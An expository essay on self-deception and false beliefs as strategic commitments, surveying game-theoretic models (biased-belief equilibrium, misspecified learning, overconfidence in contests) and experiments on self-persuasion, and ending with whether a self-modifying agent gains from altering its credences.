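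A false belief is probably easier to see than an intention or a disposition, because someone who holds it has no reason to hide it. The buyer can ask the seller about his mortgage in ten different ways and get consistent answers. But a buyer who learns what the seller believes also learns which document would change the seller's mind.

Changed preferences are more secure, partly because the person who has them wants to keep them. Once Kavka's defender has come to value revenge, it will see a return to its old values as weakness. Kavka argues that a country that already has such values may be wrong to reform itself while it still needs to deter an attack. Outsiders have more trouble seeing preferences than beliefs, because anyone can claim to be proud or vengeful, and a show of temper is easy to put on. They may have to rely on what the agent did the last time someone tested it, and a country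 can't build up a record of nuclear retaliation.

Someone who has changed only their disposition still has their old aims and beliefs, and so has a reason to overcome the disposition as soon as it works against those aims. Parfit illustrates this with two people on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb, and the other protects himself by learning to ignore all threats. In a careless moment, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so the other man will soon be free if he hands one over. He would be foolish to let the disposition kill him, even if it has saved his life before. But if he can drop the disposition whenever it becomes dangerous, and the bomber knows this, it will not protect him.

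The robbery victim's drug avoids both problems. The robber sees him take it, and in one version Parfit suggests it also gives people a characteristic look in the eyes. The man can't overcome the effects while the robber is there, but they wear off afterwards. Few real dispositions have all these features. The closest equivalent is an external machine, such as the doomsday device Wapner mentions, which would retaliate automatically after a nuclear attack. Computer programs that can read each other's code might also be able to check dispositions directly.

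The house seller has no such drug. An intention is even easier to undo than a disposition, because he only has to change his mind. He could try to become a proud man who would rather lose a sale than accept a low price. That might get him 250 for the house, but he would still have the same pride when he sold his car, and it could lose him that sale.

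## False beliefs as commitments in games

In the house sale, only the seller changes his beliefs, but in most rivalries both sides could do so. Game theorists have therefore asked which false beliefs would last, meaning that neither side could do better by switching to another belief, given the other side's belief. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, answer this for two-player games. They don't explain how people come to hold such beliefs, beyond suggesting that desires and fears play a part when the evidence is not decisive.

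### Playing against an imagined rival

Each player in Heller and Winter's theory has a *biased-belief function*, ψ, which maps the rival's actual strategy to the one the player thinks the rival is using. For example, a firm that always underestimates its rival's output by a quarter has ψ(*s*) = 0.75*s*, and a firm with accurate beliefs has ψ(*s*) = *s*. A firm with a *blind* belief perceives the same output whatever its rival produces.

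In a biased-belief equilibrium, the strategies and the biases fit together as follows:

1. Each player chooses a best reply to the strategy it perceives, which may not be the real one.
2. Both players do this at once, so neither wants to change its strategy given what it thinks the other is doing.
3. The players receive the payoffs that their real strategies produce.
4. Neither player would get a higher real payoff from a different bias, once both had adjusted their strategies to the change.

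A player's change of bias can lead to several outcomes. The main version of the theory requires only that the player not gain from the change in at least one plausible outcome. An outcome is implausible if a player reacts to something that it cannot perceive. Players must also correctly perceive the direction of a change in a rival's action. If the rival produces more, a player may misjudge how much more, but may not think that the rival is producing less. Heller and Winter show that without either of these restrictions, nearly any outcome could be an equilibrium in many games, so the theory would predict very little.

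### A firm that thinks it is alone

Suppose two firms choose their outputs, *s*₁ and *s*₂, at the same time. The price is 1 − *s*₁ − *s*₂ and production costs nothing, so firm 1 earns *s*₁(1 − *s*₁ − *s*₂). Its best reply is to make (1 − *s*₂)/2. If both firms have accurate beliefs, each makes 1/3 and earns 1/9. (Economists call this a Cournot game.)

Now suppose firm 1 becomes convinced that firm 2 will produce nothing. Its best reply is to produce 1/2. Firm 2 can see that firm 1 will do this, and its own best reply is to produce 1/4. The price falls to 1/4, so firm 2 earns 1/16 and firm 1 earns 1/8, which is more than firm 1 earned when its belief about firm 2 was correct.

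Firm 1 would also choose an output of 1/2 if it could commit itself first and let firm 2 respond. Economists call this the *Stackelberg* output. The false belief gives firm 1 the advantage of moving first. Neither firm can now gain from a different bias. Firm 1 will make 1/2 whatever firm 2 does, so firm 2 can't do better than to make 1/4. Firm 1 can't earn more than 1/8 against a rival that always makes its best reply. Heller and Winter prove that every game has an equilibrium of this kind, in which one player sticks to its choice whatever the other does, and the other has accurate beliefs.

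But firm 2 could have become stubborn instead. If each firm is convinced that it is alone, each produces 1/2, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. The next table shows the real payoffs, with firm 1's first.

| | Firm 2 has accurate beliefs | Firm 2 thinks it is alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 has accurate beliefs** | 1/9, 1/9 | 1/16, 1/8 |
| **Firm 1 thinks it is alone** | 1/8, 1/16 | 0, 0 |

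The choice between these two beliefs is a game of chicken, in which being stubborn corresponds to driving straight on. As with the two drivers, there is also an equilibrium in which each firm chooses at random. Let *q* be the probability that a firm thinks it is alone. A firm with accurate beliefs then earns (1 − *q*)/9 + *q*/16 on average, and a stubborn one earns (1 − *q*)/8. These are equal when (1 − *q*)/72 = *q*/16, which gives *q* = 2/11. Each firm then earns 9/88 on average, or about 0.102, which is less than the 0.111 that both would earn if neither could deceive itself.

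If firms could choose any belief, they would have another way to avoid the collision. Each could believe that the other makes 1/3 and ignore any evidence to the contrary. Both beliefs would be true, and neither firm could gain by adopting a different fixed belief, because its rival would not react. Heller and Winter show that correct beliefs held regardless of evidence can support any Nash equilibrium in this way. Firms whose beliefs are accurate but still respond to what their rival does are more vulnerable, because each can exploit the other's willingness to adjust.

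### When wishful thinking pays

The firm that thinks it is alone is engaging in *wishful thinking*, which here means believing that the other player is doing something better for oneself than what they are really doing. Heller and Winter prove that in two common kinds of game, biases that last are wishful, if they distort anything at all. (They set aside players who are already doing as much or as little as the game allows.)

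The output game is one of *strategic substitutes*, in which the more one player does, the less the other wants to do. A firm that underestimates its rival produces more, which leads the rival to produce less. In a game of *strategic complements*, the more one player does, the more the other wants to do. Heller and Winter's main example is a pair of shops at opposite ends of a street. Customers are spread evenly along the street, and each buys one item from whichever shop is cheaper, including the cost of getting there. If crossing the street costs 1, a shop's best reply to a price of *s* is (*s* + 1)/2, as long as *s* is no more than 3. Shops with accurate beliefs therefore each charge 1 and earn 1/2.

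Suppose instead that each shop perceives its rival's price *s* as 2*s* − 1, so that it mistakes 2 for 3. Its best reply to the perceived price is then *s*, so it always matches its rival. Both shops can charge 2 and earn 1 each. If one shop came to see prices accurately, it would undercut the other, the other would match the cut, and both would end up back at a price of 1.

Wishful thinking by both sides helps the shops but hurts the firms in the output game. If each firm thinks its rival produces 1/4 less than it does, each produces 5/12 and earns about 0.069 instead of 0.111. The firms' customers benefit because the price falls from 1/3 to 1/6, while the shops' customers pay twice as much. The more wishful of two shops earns less than the other, so a shop would prefer its rival to do most of the wishful thinking.

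Pessimism helps a player in games where more effort from player 1 discourages player 2, but more effort from player 2 encourages player 1. If player 1 underestimates player 2, player 1 does less, which leads player 2 to do more. If player 2 underestimates player 1, player 2 does more, which leads player 1 to do more. In both cases, the pessimist gains from the other player's extra effort.

Heller and Winter illustrate this with a coin game. Player 1 gains 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the reverse holds for player 2. Whenever a player shows heads, the other player also gains 3. Players with accurate beliefs show heads half the time and average 1.5 each. In one of the biased equilibria, each shows heads three-quarters of the time while thinking the other does so only half the time. Player 1 then averages 2.5 and player 2 averages 2. Games like this seem to be less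 common, so the theory predicts that wishful thinking is more common than pessimism.

In some games these biases make no difference. If either player has an action that is strictly best whatever the other does, the outcome must be an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, biases that last don't change the payoffs. The first result applies to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A player who wrongly expects the other to cooperate still does better by defecting, so no false belief about the other's action can lead a player to cooperate.

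A bias can sustain cooperation if the game is changed slightly. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 10 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 11 and the cooperator gets nothing. Heller and Winter add a third action, withdrawal, which leaves both players with nothing. They then imagine players who mistake a plan to cooperate for a plan to withdraw, but recognize a plan to defect. A player who expects the other to withdraw will get nothing whatever they do, so they may as well cooperate. Neither gains by planning to defect, because the other would recognize the plan and defect too. Both therefore cooperate and get 10. But this bias breaks the theory's rule about the direction of change, since the more likely the other player is to cooperate, the more certain withdrawal seems. It is also hard to see how anyone would acquire such a bias.

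### What the gain depends on

The stubborn firm gains only because its rival notices and cuts its output. If firm 2 kept making 1/3, the price would be 1/6 and firm 1 would earn 1/12, less than the 1/9 it started with. Suppose firm 2 notices with probability *p* and otherwise keeps making 1/3. Firm 1 then gains on average only if *p*/8 + (1 − *p*)/12 is more than 1/9, which requires *p* to be above 2/3.

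Smaller errors can be profitable even if the rival rarely notices them. A firm that thinks its rival produces 0.30 instead of 1/3 will produce 0.35. Its profit rises by about 0.0026 if the rival notices and falls by about 0.0003 if not, so the error is profitable on average if the rival notices at least about one time in ten. Heller and Winter find an equilibrium with one stubborn firm and one accurate firm for every value of *p*.

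| Chance that a firm notices a change in its rival (*p*) | Output the stubborn firm expects from its rival | Rival's real output | Stubborn firm's output | Stubborn firm's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The less visible beliefs are, the closer the stubborn firm stays to the truth and the less it gains. The predictions about wishful thinking and pessimism hold for any value of *p*. However, Heller and Winter's guarantee that the full range of biased outcomes will last applies only when players nearly always notice a change.

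Firm 1 also has to act on its belief. If firm 2 has cut its output to 1/4 and firm 1 was only pretending to expect no competition, firm 1 would earn more by producing 3/8 than 1/2, for a profit of 9/64 (about 0.141). If firm 2 expected this, it would not cut its output so far.

Finally, the false belief has to last. This is difficult for firm 1, which expects a price of 1/2 and gets 1/4 every time it sells something. Heller and Winter accept that clear evidence may correct a bias. They list some things that could protect one, such as reading a newspaper with a strong political slant, following a religion or ideology with a definite view of how people behave, or having a naive or narcissistic personality. Other people can often observe these things, so they may also reveal the bias. But firm 1 would still see the market price even if it read a slanted newspaper.

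Heller and Winter's main explanation of how biases could last is evolutionary. People pick up biases from others rather than choosing them, and are more likely to copy those who have done well. An example with two partners shows how accurate beliefs could die out. Each partner chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and earns the product of the two efforts minus the square of their own effort divided by 1.6. The best reply is to make 80% of the other partner's effort, so partners with accurate beliefs keep cutting back until neither makes any effort. Partners who overestimate each other's effort by a quarter, up to the maximum of 1, match it instead. They can settle at 0.8 and earn 0.24 each.

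Suppose a few people with accurate beliefs join. A newcomer cuts back to 0.64 and at first earns slightly more, 0.256. The partner recognizes that the newcomer belongs to a different group and learns to match the cut. The newcomer then drops to 0.51, the partner follows, and in the end neither does anything. People who join later see that those with accurate beliefs earn nothing, and copy the other group. Partners need to tell the two groups apart, but they don't need to know what the newcomers believe.

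The theory can also describe *delegation*, in which each owner of a firm hires a manager and the managers play the game. An owner who knows the facts could choose a manager who doesn't. Nobody then has to believe something at will, because one person makes the plan and another holds the belief. This works only if rivals know what the manager believes and the owner leaves the manager in charge. Once the rival has cut its output to 1/4, an owner who could step in would reduce the firm's output to 3/8, as would a firm that had only pretended to hold the belief.

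### Wrong models that fit the evidence

A false belief is safer if it correctly predicts what its holder will see. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober 2020, revised 2025) studies people who learn from experience but never consider the true explanation. In its version of the output game, firms know each other's outputs and use the market price to learn about demand. The true price is still 1 − *s*₁ − *s*₂ on average, but firm 1 assumes that each extra unit lowers the price by only half as much as it does.

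Suppose firm 1 makes 1/2 and firm 2 makes 1/4, so the average price is 1/4. Firm 1 believes that each unit of output lowers the price by 1/2. It infers that the price at zero output would be 5/8, since 5/8 − 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/4. Given these beliefs, its best reply to firm 2 is its current output of 1/2. It earns 1/8, as much as the firm that thought it was alone, but the average price matches its prediction. If it made more while firm 2's output stayed the same, the price would fall twice as fast as it expected. He and Libgober assume that even then it would revise only its estimate of the price at zero output, not its belief about the slope.

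Another mistaken belief predicts the price even better. Suppose firm 1 thinks that the price is (1 − *s*₁)/2 and that its rival's output makes no difference. He and Libgober compare this to an *illusion of control*. Firm 2 always replies with (1 − *s*₁)/2, so the real price is 1 − *s*₁ − (1 − *s*₁)/2, which equals (1 − *s*₁)/2. Once firm 2 has responded, firm 1's prediction is therefore right at every output it tries. Firm 1 again chooses 1/2, because it mistakes its rival's reactions for a fact about the market.

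People who learn can also adapt their commitments to the situation, which a fixed false belief does not allow. In another of He and Libgober's examples, players have three actions and the payoff is the chance of a good outcome. They are in situation A or B but can't directly observe which. The next table shows how well a newcomer would do against opponents with accurate beliefs if the two situations are equally likely.

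| Newcomer | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has accurate beliefs | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Always chooses action 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Always chooses action 2 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Always chooses action 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Has an illusion of control, but learns | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The newcomer in the last row considers two hypotheses, and under both the result depends only on the newcomer's own action. Under the first, the three actions succeed 10%, 30% and 20% of the time; under the second, 50%, 14% and 40%. If the newcomer believed the first hypothesis in situation B, they would choose action 2 and succeed 14% of the time instead of the expected 30%. They would then switch to the second hypothesis and choose action 1. Both hypotheses are false, but the evidence leads the newcomer to the more profitable one in each situation. No fixed belief about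 the game could average more than 0.325 here, so a false belief does better than accurate ones only if the newcomer can revise it in light of evidence.

He and Libgober prove that a wrong model like this exists in a wide range of games with finitely many actions. The main conditions are that people with accurate beliefs don't already get the best commitment payoff in every situation, and that experience can distinguish the situations. Opponents must also be able to tell who holds which model. If they never can, and there is only one situation, people with a wrong model can't earn more than people with accurate beliefs.

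A wrong model can even sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if it concerns the payoffs instead of the other player's action. He and Libgober describe two people who each invest 1 or 2. In one version that meets their conditions, each unit invested returns an amount equal to the total investment, and investing 2 costs an extra 5.5. Each person earns 2 if both invest 1, and 2.5 if both invest 2. If only one invests 2, that person earns 0.5 and the other 3. So each person earns more by investing 1, whatever the other does.

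Now suppose that some people think the return is *b* times the total investment, minus 6, and estimate *b* from experience. When two of them both invest 2, the return is 4, so they conclude that *b* is 2.5. Each then expects that cutting back to 1 would reduce the return to 1.5, when it would really be 3. They keep investing 2 because they overestimate how much the return would fall if they invested less.

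Like Gauthier's constrained maximizers, these people do better than others only if there are enough of them. If they are rare, they mostly meet people with accurate beliefs, who invest 1. They conclude from these meetings that *b* is 3, keep investing 2 and earn 0.5, while people with accurate beliefs earn 2. If they are common, they conclude from meeting each other that *b* is 2.5. They then invest 2 with each other and 1 with everyone else, and earn 2.5, while people with accurate beliefs earn 2.

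In other games, people with true and false beliefs can coexist. In the *centipede game*, two players take turns to continue or stop. Each continuation increases the total payoff, but the player who continued loses out if the other stops next. Players who understand each other perfectly stop at once and get nothing. In a model by He and Libgober, some people assume that an opponent is equally likely to stop at every turn. They overestimate the chance of stopping at the start and underestimate it at the end, so they continue until almost the last turn. When there are six turns, each continuation adds 1 to the total, and the possible loss is 1.5, the population can settle at 62.5% people with this false belief and 37.5% with accurate beliefs. But in a more competitive version, where a player gets nothing if the other stops, people with accurate beliefs always do better when play continues as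 long as possible.

### Overconfident workers and contestants

Hvide's (2000) model, from twenty years before Heller and Winter's, is closer to the house sale. In *Pragmatic Beliefs and Overconfidence*, Hvide defines a *pragmatic belief* as the one that gives an agent the highest material payoff, and looks for the pragmatic belief of a worker applying for a job. A firm makes the worker a single offer. If the worker refuses, they take whatever a second firm offers later. The first firm knows how much the worker would produce for it and what the worker expects from the second firm.

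Suppose the worker's output at the first firm and the later offer are both equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The later offer is worth 1/2 on average. If the worker expects it to be *w*, the first firm has to offer *w*, and will do so only if the worker would produce at least that much, which has a chance of 1 − *w*. The worker's real average payoff is therefore

(1 − *w*)*w* + *w*/2.

A worker who correctly expects 1/2 gets 1/2. Expecting 3/4 is best for the worker, who then gets 9/16. This belief lowers the chance of an acceptable first offer from one half to one quarter, but makes that offer higher. The first firm's average profit falls from 1/8 to 1/32.

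Hvide does not claim that workers adopt this belief on purpose. People might gradually learn which ways of forming beliefs are rewarding, or those who had rewarding beliefs might do better and become more common. The calculation assumes that the worker learns nothing from the first offer, although a low offer might make a sensible person wonder whether they expected too much.

Overconfidence could also help people in competitions for promotion. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Learning and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, cite research that classed about 40% of the chief executives of S&P 1500 companies as overconfident. They model a newcomer who has to win a semifinal and then a final against rivals with a known ability of 1. The newcomer may have high or low ability and overestimates the chance that it is high. The rivals know this. In each round, a player's chance of winning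 is their ability times their effort, divided by the sum of that product for both players.

In this kind of contest, people try hardest when the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose the newcomer's ability is either 0.25 or 2. An ability of 2 is a closer match for the rivals than 0.25, so a newcomer who is too confident of having 2 works harder in the final than the rival does. If the two possible abilities are 0.5 and 4, the overconfident newcomer expects to outclass the rival and works less hard than the rival. In general, an overconfident newcomer works harder than the rival in the final if the product of the newcomer's two possible abilities is below 1, and less hard if it is above 1.

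If the product is 1, both finalists work equally hard, but in the semifinal a more overconfident newcomer works harder relative to the rival. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that in this case overconfidence raises the newcomer's true chance of winning the whole contest. The effect on effort differs in other models. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris report that people who underestimate the cost of effort work harder in a single contest, while in their earlier research, people who overestimated their ability worked less hard.

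Winning can make the newcomer more overconfident if the newcomer was unlikely to have high ability in the first place. Suppose the possible abilities are 0.5 and 2, both semifinalists make the same effort, and the newcomer's chance of having high ability is 10%, though the newcomer thinks it is 30%. After a win, the true chance rises to 18% and the newcomer's estimate to 46%, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 28. If the newcomer instead starts with a true chance of 70% and an estimate of 90%, a win shrinks the gap from 20 points to 12.

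Overconfidence can raise a person's chance of winning a contest but lower their average payoff, because effort is costly. Suppose two equally able people compete for a prize of 1, each unit of effort costs 1, and each person's chance of winning is their share of the total effort. With accurate beliefs, both make an effort of 0.25 and expect to gain 0.25. If one of them thinks that effort costs only 0.8, and the other can see this, the overconfident one wins 56% of the time but gains slightly less on average, about 0.247. A false belief can help against a weaker rival, for whom effort costs 1.5. A stronger player who thinks that their own effort costs 0.5, when it really costs 1, gains 0.375 on average instead of 0.36, because the rival makes less effort. Because companies promote the people who win, they could end up with overconfident managers even when those managers would have been better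 off with accurate beliefs.

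## Experiments on self-deception and persuasion

In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people may deceive themselves because it helps them to deceive others. *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) describes the theory that Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel built on this idea in 2011. A liar has to keep two versions of events in mind, and the effort may show, for example in slow answers. Someone who sincerely believes the falsehood avoids both problems. In this theory the audience is somebody else, unlike when people send signals to themselves for reassurance.

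Experimenters can test the theory by breaking it into three claims:

1. People who have a reason to persuade others come to believe what they want others to believe.
2. The new belief makes them more persuasive.
3. They gain more from persuading people than they lose by being wrong.

### Expecting to persuade someone

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) tested the first claim with 288 people in Munich. The participants were put in anonymous groups of four and spent ten minutes on puzzles from an intelligence test. Half then learned that they would meet four "employers" face to face and could earn €15 if one of the employers, chosen at random, ranked them in the top two of their group. The other half, who would later play the employers, did not yet know about the meetings. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, with a €3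 prize to encourage accuracy.

Half the participants are in the top two by definition, so accurate answers should average about 50%. The uninformed group averaged 57.8%, and those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0%. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and would not have been significant without one uninformed participant who answered 5%. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 54.4% against 60.8% (p = 0.006). Participants answered before meeting anyone, so expecting to meet someone was enough to change what they reported.

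Soldà and colleagues gave 600 Americans an online general-knowledge quiz. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and only afterwards learned that they could also earn money by estimating their score accurately. The others did the two tasks in the opposite order. Those who wrote the essay first guessed that they had 23.2 answers right on average, against 22.5 for the others. Both groups had scored nearly 24, so the first group's guesses were more accurate. Both groups greatly overestimated their rank, but those who wrote first did so more, guessing that they had beaten 73% of the other participants, against 70% for the others. They made these estimates after writing, so the essay itself may have persuaded them, as seems to have happened with the students who argued for higher tuition fees.

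Some participants could check their answers to ten questions of their choice before starting their first task. Those about to write the essay had got 80% of their chosen questions right, the same as on the whole quiz, so their sample was not flattering. Those about to estimate their score had picked unusually hard questions and got 67% of them right. In a follow-up with 100 students in a laboratory, the essay writers did choose a flattering sample, with 75% right against 63% overall. Soldà and colleagues also expected beliefs to shift more when people could choose their information, but found no clear evidence of this.

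### Arguing for a side drawn at random

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 competitive debaters at four international tournaments. A random draw decided which side each team had to defend, and teams then had 15 minutes to prepare. The debaters knew the draw was no evidence about which side was right.

The researchers asked debaters how likely it was that certain claims were true, each of which would help one side. In a debate on free movement in the EU, for example, one claim was that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area did the UK more harm than good. Before the draw, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After preparing, debaters thought the claims that helped them were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that teams on their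 side would win the same debate in other rooms. After an hour of hearing the opposing arguments, these gaps were 5.1 and 7.9 points.

Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the gap in beliefs about facts and 44% of the gap in confidence. These results fit Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory at least as well as Trivers's, and the debating study does not distinguish between the two. Mercier and Sperber think that people evolved to produce one-sided arguments to persuade others, and that persuading oneself is a by-product.

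The debating study does help answer a question the essay experiments left open, whether arguing for a view still sways people who know that it can change their minds. The tournaments' judges, who know the debating world well, predicted the effect and overestimated it only moderately. About 19% of the debaters guessed roughly what the researchers were studying, and excluding them did not make the effect any smaller. More experienced debaters were a little less affected. The gap in beliefs about facts was about 4 points among the more experienced half and 10 among the rest, but the gap in confidence was equally large in both groups.

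| Experiment | What people estimated | Gap between groups | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, first experiment | Chance of being in the top two | 4.2 points | 0.23 |
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, second experiment | Chance of being in the top two | 6.4 points | 0.32 |
| Soldà and colleagues, online | Number of correct answers | 0.65 answers | 0.11 |
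| Schwardmann and colleagues | Chance that a fact is true | 7.2 points | 0.26 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Chance that one's side wins elsewhere | 5.9 points | 0.23 |

These effects are small, and well below the average of 0.87 standard deviations that Schwardmann and colleagues calculate for seven laboratory studies, including the Munich and online experiments. To explain the difference, they suggest that journals may have favoured striking results, or that laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which opinions move easily.

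### Whether people believe what they report

People might report a belief privately without holding it. All three research teams paid for accurate answers, but the payments gave people little reason to be exact. In Munich, a computer drew a random percentage. If it was higher than the chance a participant had stated, the participant received a lottery ticket with the drawn chance of winning €3. Otherwise, the participant won €3 if they were in the top two. Someone who believes their chance is 55% but says 61% is worse off only if the computer draws a number between the two, because the lottery ticket would then have given them better odds. The average cost is 0.06²/2 × €3, or about half a cent, so participants could keep pretending to be confident at almost no cost.

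At two of the tournaments, the researchers varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. The larger prize did not shrink the gap in beliefs about facts. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, which could be due to chance. This test is weaker than a tenfold increase suggests, because under the payment rule a debater who biased an answer by 3.5 points would lose about 6 cents on average even with the €50 prize, and only if that question counted for payment.

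Privacy probably does more than payment to keep people honest. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), in *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, gave 464 people in Amsterdam a similar test and paid them for accurately stating their chance of being in the top two of four. In some sessions, these statements were not private. A "receiver" saw the figure a "sender" had stated, then chose whether to compete with the sender on test scores or take a fixed sum. Some senders earned more if the receiver stayed out, so they gained by looking strong, while others earned more if the receiver competed, so they gained by looking weak.

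Men stated an average of 65% when nobody would see the figure. Male senders stated 73% when it paid to look strong and 53% when it paid to look weak. Female senders also lowered their figures to look weak, but did not raise them to look strong. Senders learned which impression would pay only after they had finished the test, so most of these changes were probably bluffing. The payments for accuracy were too small to do much to prevent it. Stating 73% costs someone who believes 65% about 6 cents, while scaring off an equally good opponent is worth about €5.

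The male receivers' answers are harder to explain, because they stated 76% in the sessions where senders wanted to look strong, even though nobody would see their figures. Charness and colleagues suggest that men boast automatically in situations that resemble ones where boasting pays. The published version of the article, *Self-confidence and strategic behavior* (2018), describes the overconfidence as "conscious or unconscious". If a habit of boasting can affect private answers in Amsterdam, it could also have affected them in Munich.

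Schwardmann and van der Weele tested for other motives in their second experiment and found no sign that people had raised their estimates to feel less guilty about lying, to enjoy the thought of success or to seem consistent to the experimenter. The effect was stronger among participants who thought that confidence helps in the interviews, which fits Trivers's theory but would also fit a habit of boasting.

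Two other findings suggest that at least some of the change is real. On the second day of the online tournaments, the gap in debaters' beliefs about facts was still about 80% as large as it had been straight after the debates, even though they no longer had to defend those sides. Schwardmann and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chen and Gesche in which people who had earned a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. They would have had no reason to do that if they had only been pretending to customers.

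Exaggeration can also change beliefs without self-deception. In *Strategic Competition and Self-Confidence* (2023), Brilon, Grassi and colleagues compared people who had an incentive to overstate their ability, because doing so could scare off rivals, with people who had no such incentive. Overconfidence lasted only in the first group. People who won because nobody challenged them became as confident as if they had won a real contest, so a bluffer could come to believe a bluff because it worked. Those who stayed out did not revise their opinion of themselves. Hearing other people's inflated claims also made people more confident in their own ability.

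### Whether confidence persuades

To test Trivers's second claim, researchers need to change people's confidence without changing their ability. Before the interviews in Munich, each contestant saw a ball whose colour indicated, correctly three times out of four, whether they were in the top two. Chance therefore made some contestants more confident and others less. Each contestant then told four employers, in one set sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. The employers watched them for a few seconds and made their own estimates, for which they could also win money.

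Contestants who saw the encouraging ball received estimates 5.7 points higher than others who had performed equally well. Schwardmann and van der Weele calculate that each extra point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by 0.32 points, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.57. Part of this effect came from confident contestants stating higher numbers. But private confidence also raised estimates among contestants who stated the same number, so employers must have picked up something in how they spoke or looked. This is the best evidence for Trivers's idea that belief is more convincing than pretence.

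Even so, the advantage is small. Expecting to persuade someone raised private confidence by about 4 to 6 points, which at this rate would add 1 to 2 points to an employer's estimate. The confidence in this part of the experiment also came from honest feedback. Contestants who had talked themselves into it might be less convincing, especially if they half knew they had done so, like the student who threw her sherry.

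In a third of the sessions, employers first spent three minutes learning to spot signs of lying. These employers seemed to recognise contestants' ability and ignore their private confidence. But by chance, very few of the contestants they met had seen a misleading ball, so this result is little evidence of whether training protects an audience.

The other evidence is weaker. In the online quiz, reviewers guessed slightly higher scores for people who had written their essay first (22.4 against 21.8), but the difference was no longer significant after subtracting the writers' real scores. Soldà and colleagues found a significant effect of confidence on persuasion in the laboratory, but only by assuming that the order of the tasks affected the essays through confidence alone. They call this "suggestive evidence" in the abstract of their published article. Debaters whose opinions happened to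 fit the side they drew received slightly higher marks from the judges, but this difference could also be due to chance.

When the audience sees only a number, a bluff may work as well as a belief. In Amsterdam, senders wanted to look strong, and receivers could take €5.50 instead of competing. 23 of 25 receivers competed when they were at least as confident as the sender claimed to be, but only 4 of 23 did when the sender claimed to be more confident than they were. Part of this difference reflects the receivers' own confidence, but they could not see the senders' faces, so they could not tell a sender who believed a high figure from one who only typed it.

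### Whether it pays

None of these experiments directly compared what people gained from a more confident belief with what they lost by it. In Munich, misjudging one's chances cost very little and persuading an employer won €15, so a contestant who alone became more confident probably gained overall. But only two of the four contestants in each employer's ranking won, so contestants won €7.50 on average however confident the group became. If all four deceived themselves equally, their ranking would stay the same.

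The debaters' answers were less accurate than those of the judges, who had no side to defend. This cost the debaters an average of 19 cents on a question with a €5 prize and €2 on one with a €50 prize. A uniform shift of 3.5 points would account for only a small part of that loss, so much of it may have come from other differences, such as judges knowing more about the topics. The evidence that aligned beliefs earned debaters better marks is also weak.

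Being wrong usually has worse consequences outside the laboratory. Schwardmann and colleagues mention research suggesting that financial advisers put their own savings into the poorly performing funds they earn commissions on. Such advisers may sell more because they believe in their products, but they lose money along with their customers.

### Persuading people and binding oneself

The participants did not set out to change their beliefs. Preparing one side of a debate may be enough to change them. An agent could use this effect deliberately by volunteering to argue for the belief it wants, but it would gain little. If arguing raised the house seller's credence in the false balance of 250 from zero to 0.07, his lowest price would rise from 200 to 203.5 and his expected gain from zero to about 3.4, compared with 25 if he fully believed it.

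Persuasion also works differently from commitment. A contestant's confidence matters to an employer only as a clue to the test score, so an employer who saw the score would ignore it. The house seller's belief works even on a buyer who knows the true balance, because it makes the seller refuse low offers. The contestants in Munich had no offers to refuse, so their experiment could not show whether a shifted belief would hold when acting on it would lose them money.

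Bargaining experiments come closer to the house sale. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, 94 people negotiated in pairs over an imaginary lawsuit. Some learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others only afterwards. Pairs who knew their sides while reading were about $26,000 further apart on what would be fair. When Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019, the effects were about half as large. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, self-serving views of this kind make people less willing to compromise. The house seller needs his false belief to have this effect, but in the experiment both sides acquired such beliefs, which could keep them from reaching a deal.

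## Whether an agent able to rewrite itself should change its credences

Preparing one side of a debate moves people's beliefs by only a few percentage points. A computer program that could edit its own code might set a credence to any value directly, without writing essays or attending church services. Whether it should do so depends on what it would lose by holding the new credence.

### The price of a wrong number

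When nobody reacts to what an agent believes, an inaccurate credence can lead it to a worse decision. For example, an agent has a 10% risk of losing 100 in a fire, and an insurer offers full cover for 15. The cover is worth 10 on average, so an agent with an accurate credence turns it down. An agent that puts the risk at 30% thinks the cover is worth 30, so it pays the 15 and loses 5 on average.

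The mistake matters only at some prices, since both agents would buy the cover at 8 and refuse it at 40. If the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, an error of *e* in the credence costs 50*e*² on average, which is 2 for an error of 0.2 and 0.005 for an error of 0.01.

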